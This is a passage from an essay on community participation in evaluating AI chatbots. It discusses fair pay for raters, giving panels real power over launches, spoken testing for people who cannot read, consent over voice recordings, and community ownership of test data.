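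The work can also be extractive, with a community supplying knowledge and effort while somebody else gets most of the benefit. Fair pay is part of the answer. STELA paid its participants $75 an hour. Samiksha's pilot paid 10 rupees per question and 20 per evaluation task, and Karya says that it pays well above India's minimum wage. Whether a piece rate is fair depends on how long each piece takes. Someone who needed ten minutes to write a good question would earn 60 rupees an hour. The organisations that advised Samiksha received no payment, though the team planned to change this. Hamna and colleagues found them willing to help but too busy for more than a few hours of interviews, so unpaid consultation favours organisations that can spare the staff.

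Paying workers does not make them candid, however. In the pilot, workers became much more willing to criticise the answers once they understood that they were the evaluators and that nobody was testing them.

### Participation without power

A community could write every evaluation question, be paid well and still have no power over the product. If its members find that a health chatbot gives dangerous advice, the developer can still launch it, and may find the launch easier to defend because it consulted them. Members who are asked only to compare two chatbots also have no chance to say that they would prefer a nurse to either one.

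Defenders of participation can reply that published findings are useful to others, such as journalists, regulators and governments deciding which chatbot to buy. Outside pressure can work. Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* credits years of research and advocacy, partly by civil society, for a 2026 commitment on multilingual evaluation of AI models. Better testing is valuable, but a company could test its models in 50 languages without changing anything in response.

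The objection is therefore correct about most current projects, but it is a reason to give participants more power, not to stop asking them. A government buying a health chatbot could agree with a panel of villagers not to launch it until, say, 75% of rural users can follow the advice and doctors find no dangerous errors. The government could also promise to answer the panel's other complaints publicly by a fixed date.

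An unlimited veto would be harder to justify. Bergman and colleagues warn that a community's rules can conflict with human rights, and a panel could also block a service that many of its neighbours need. As with individual raters, the developer or government should state in advance the grounds for overruling the panel.

### People who do not read

Most of these methods assume that participants can read. Samiksha's raters could explain some of their scores aloud, but the answers they judged were written. An interviewer could read the answers to participants, as in a household survey, and participants could speak their own questions.

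Reading a form aloud isn't enough. Samiksha allowed answers of up to 400 words. At 150 words a minute, two answers of that length would take more than five minutes to hear, and by then many listeners would have forgotten the start of the first. Evaluators could use shorter answers, let people replay them, and vary which one comes first. They could also ask listeners to repeat the advice in their own words, because a rating scale wouldn't catch someone who calls an answer clear but gets the dose wrong.

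Written and spoken tests can give different results for good reasons. A listener won't notice bad spelling but will have trouble with a mispronounced medicine name or a long list. A developer who plans to offer both written and spoken versions needs to test both. Spoken questions also preserve dialect, which a transcriber may change into the standard language before a model receives the text. Keeping the original recording lets researchers check for this.

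### Consent and refusal

Recordings can identify participants even without names attached, because neighbours may recognise a voice. A person who agrees to answer questions for an hour has not agreed to let evaluators publish the recording or train a commercial model on it. Evaluators should ask about each use separately, in the participant's own language and aloud if necessary. They should also say when withdrawal will stop being possible, because removing a recording's influence from a finished model is much harder than deleting the file.

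People may refuse only part of an evaluation. Workers in Samiksha's pilot could skip any topic, including reproductive health, and STELA's participants could skip any question about a conversation and leave at any time. Evaluators should report how often people refuse, because refusals can bias a result just as gaps in a sampling frame can. If most women skip the questions on contraception, replacing them with more willing participants would hide the problem, and pressing them to answer would be worse. A female interviewer or a more private place might help, as long as the women can still refuse.

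A community may also want control that lasts beyond one project. Marivate describes licences and other arrangements under which speakers keep ownership of their language data and decide who may use it. Such control can conflict with open science, since other researchers can't check a test they aren't allowed to see. But it can also help evaluation, because developers may train on public questions, deliberately or not, and a high score then means little. A community that controlled access could let independent researchers run the test without giving the questions to the companies whose models are being tested. It could also refuse a company that wanted the questions only as training data.
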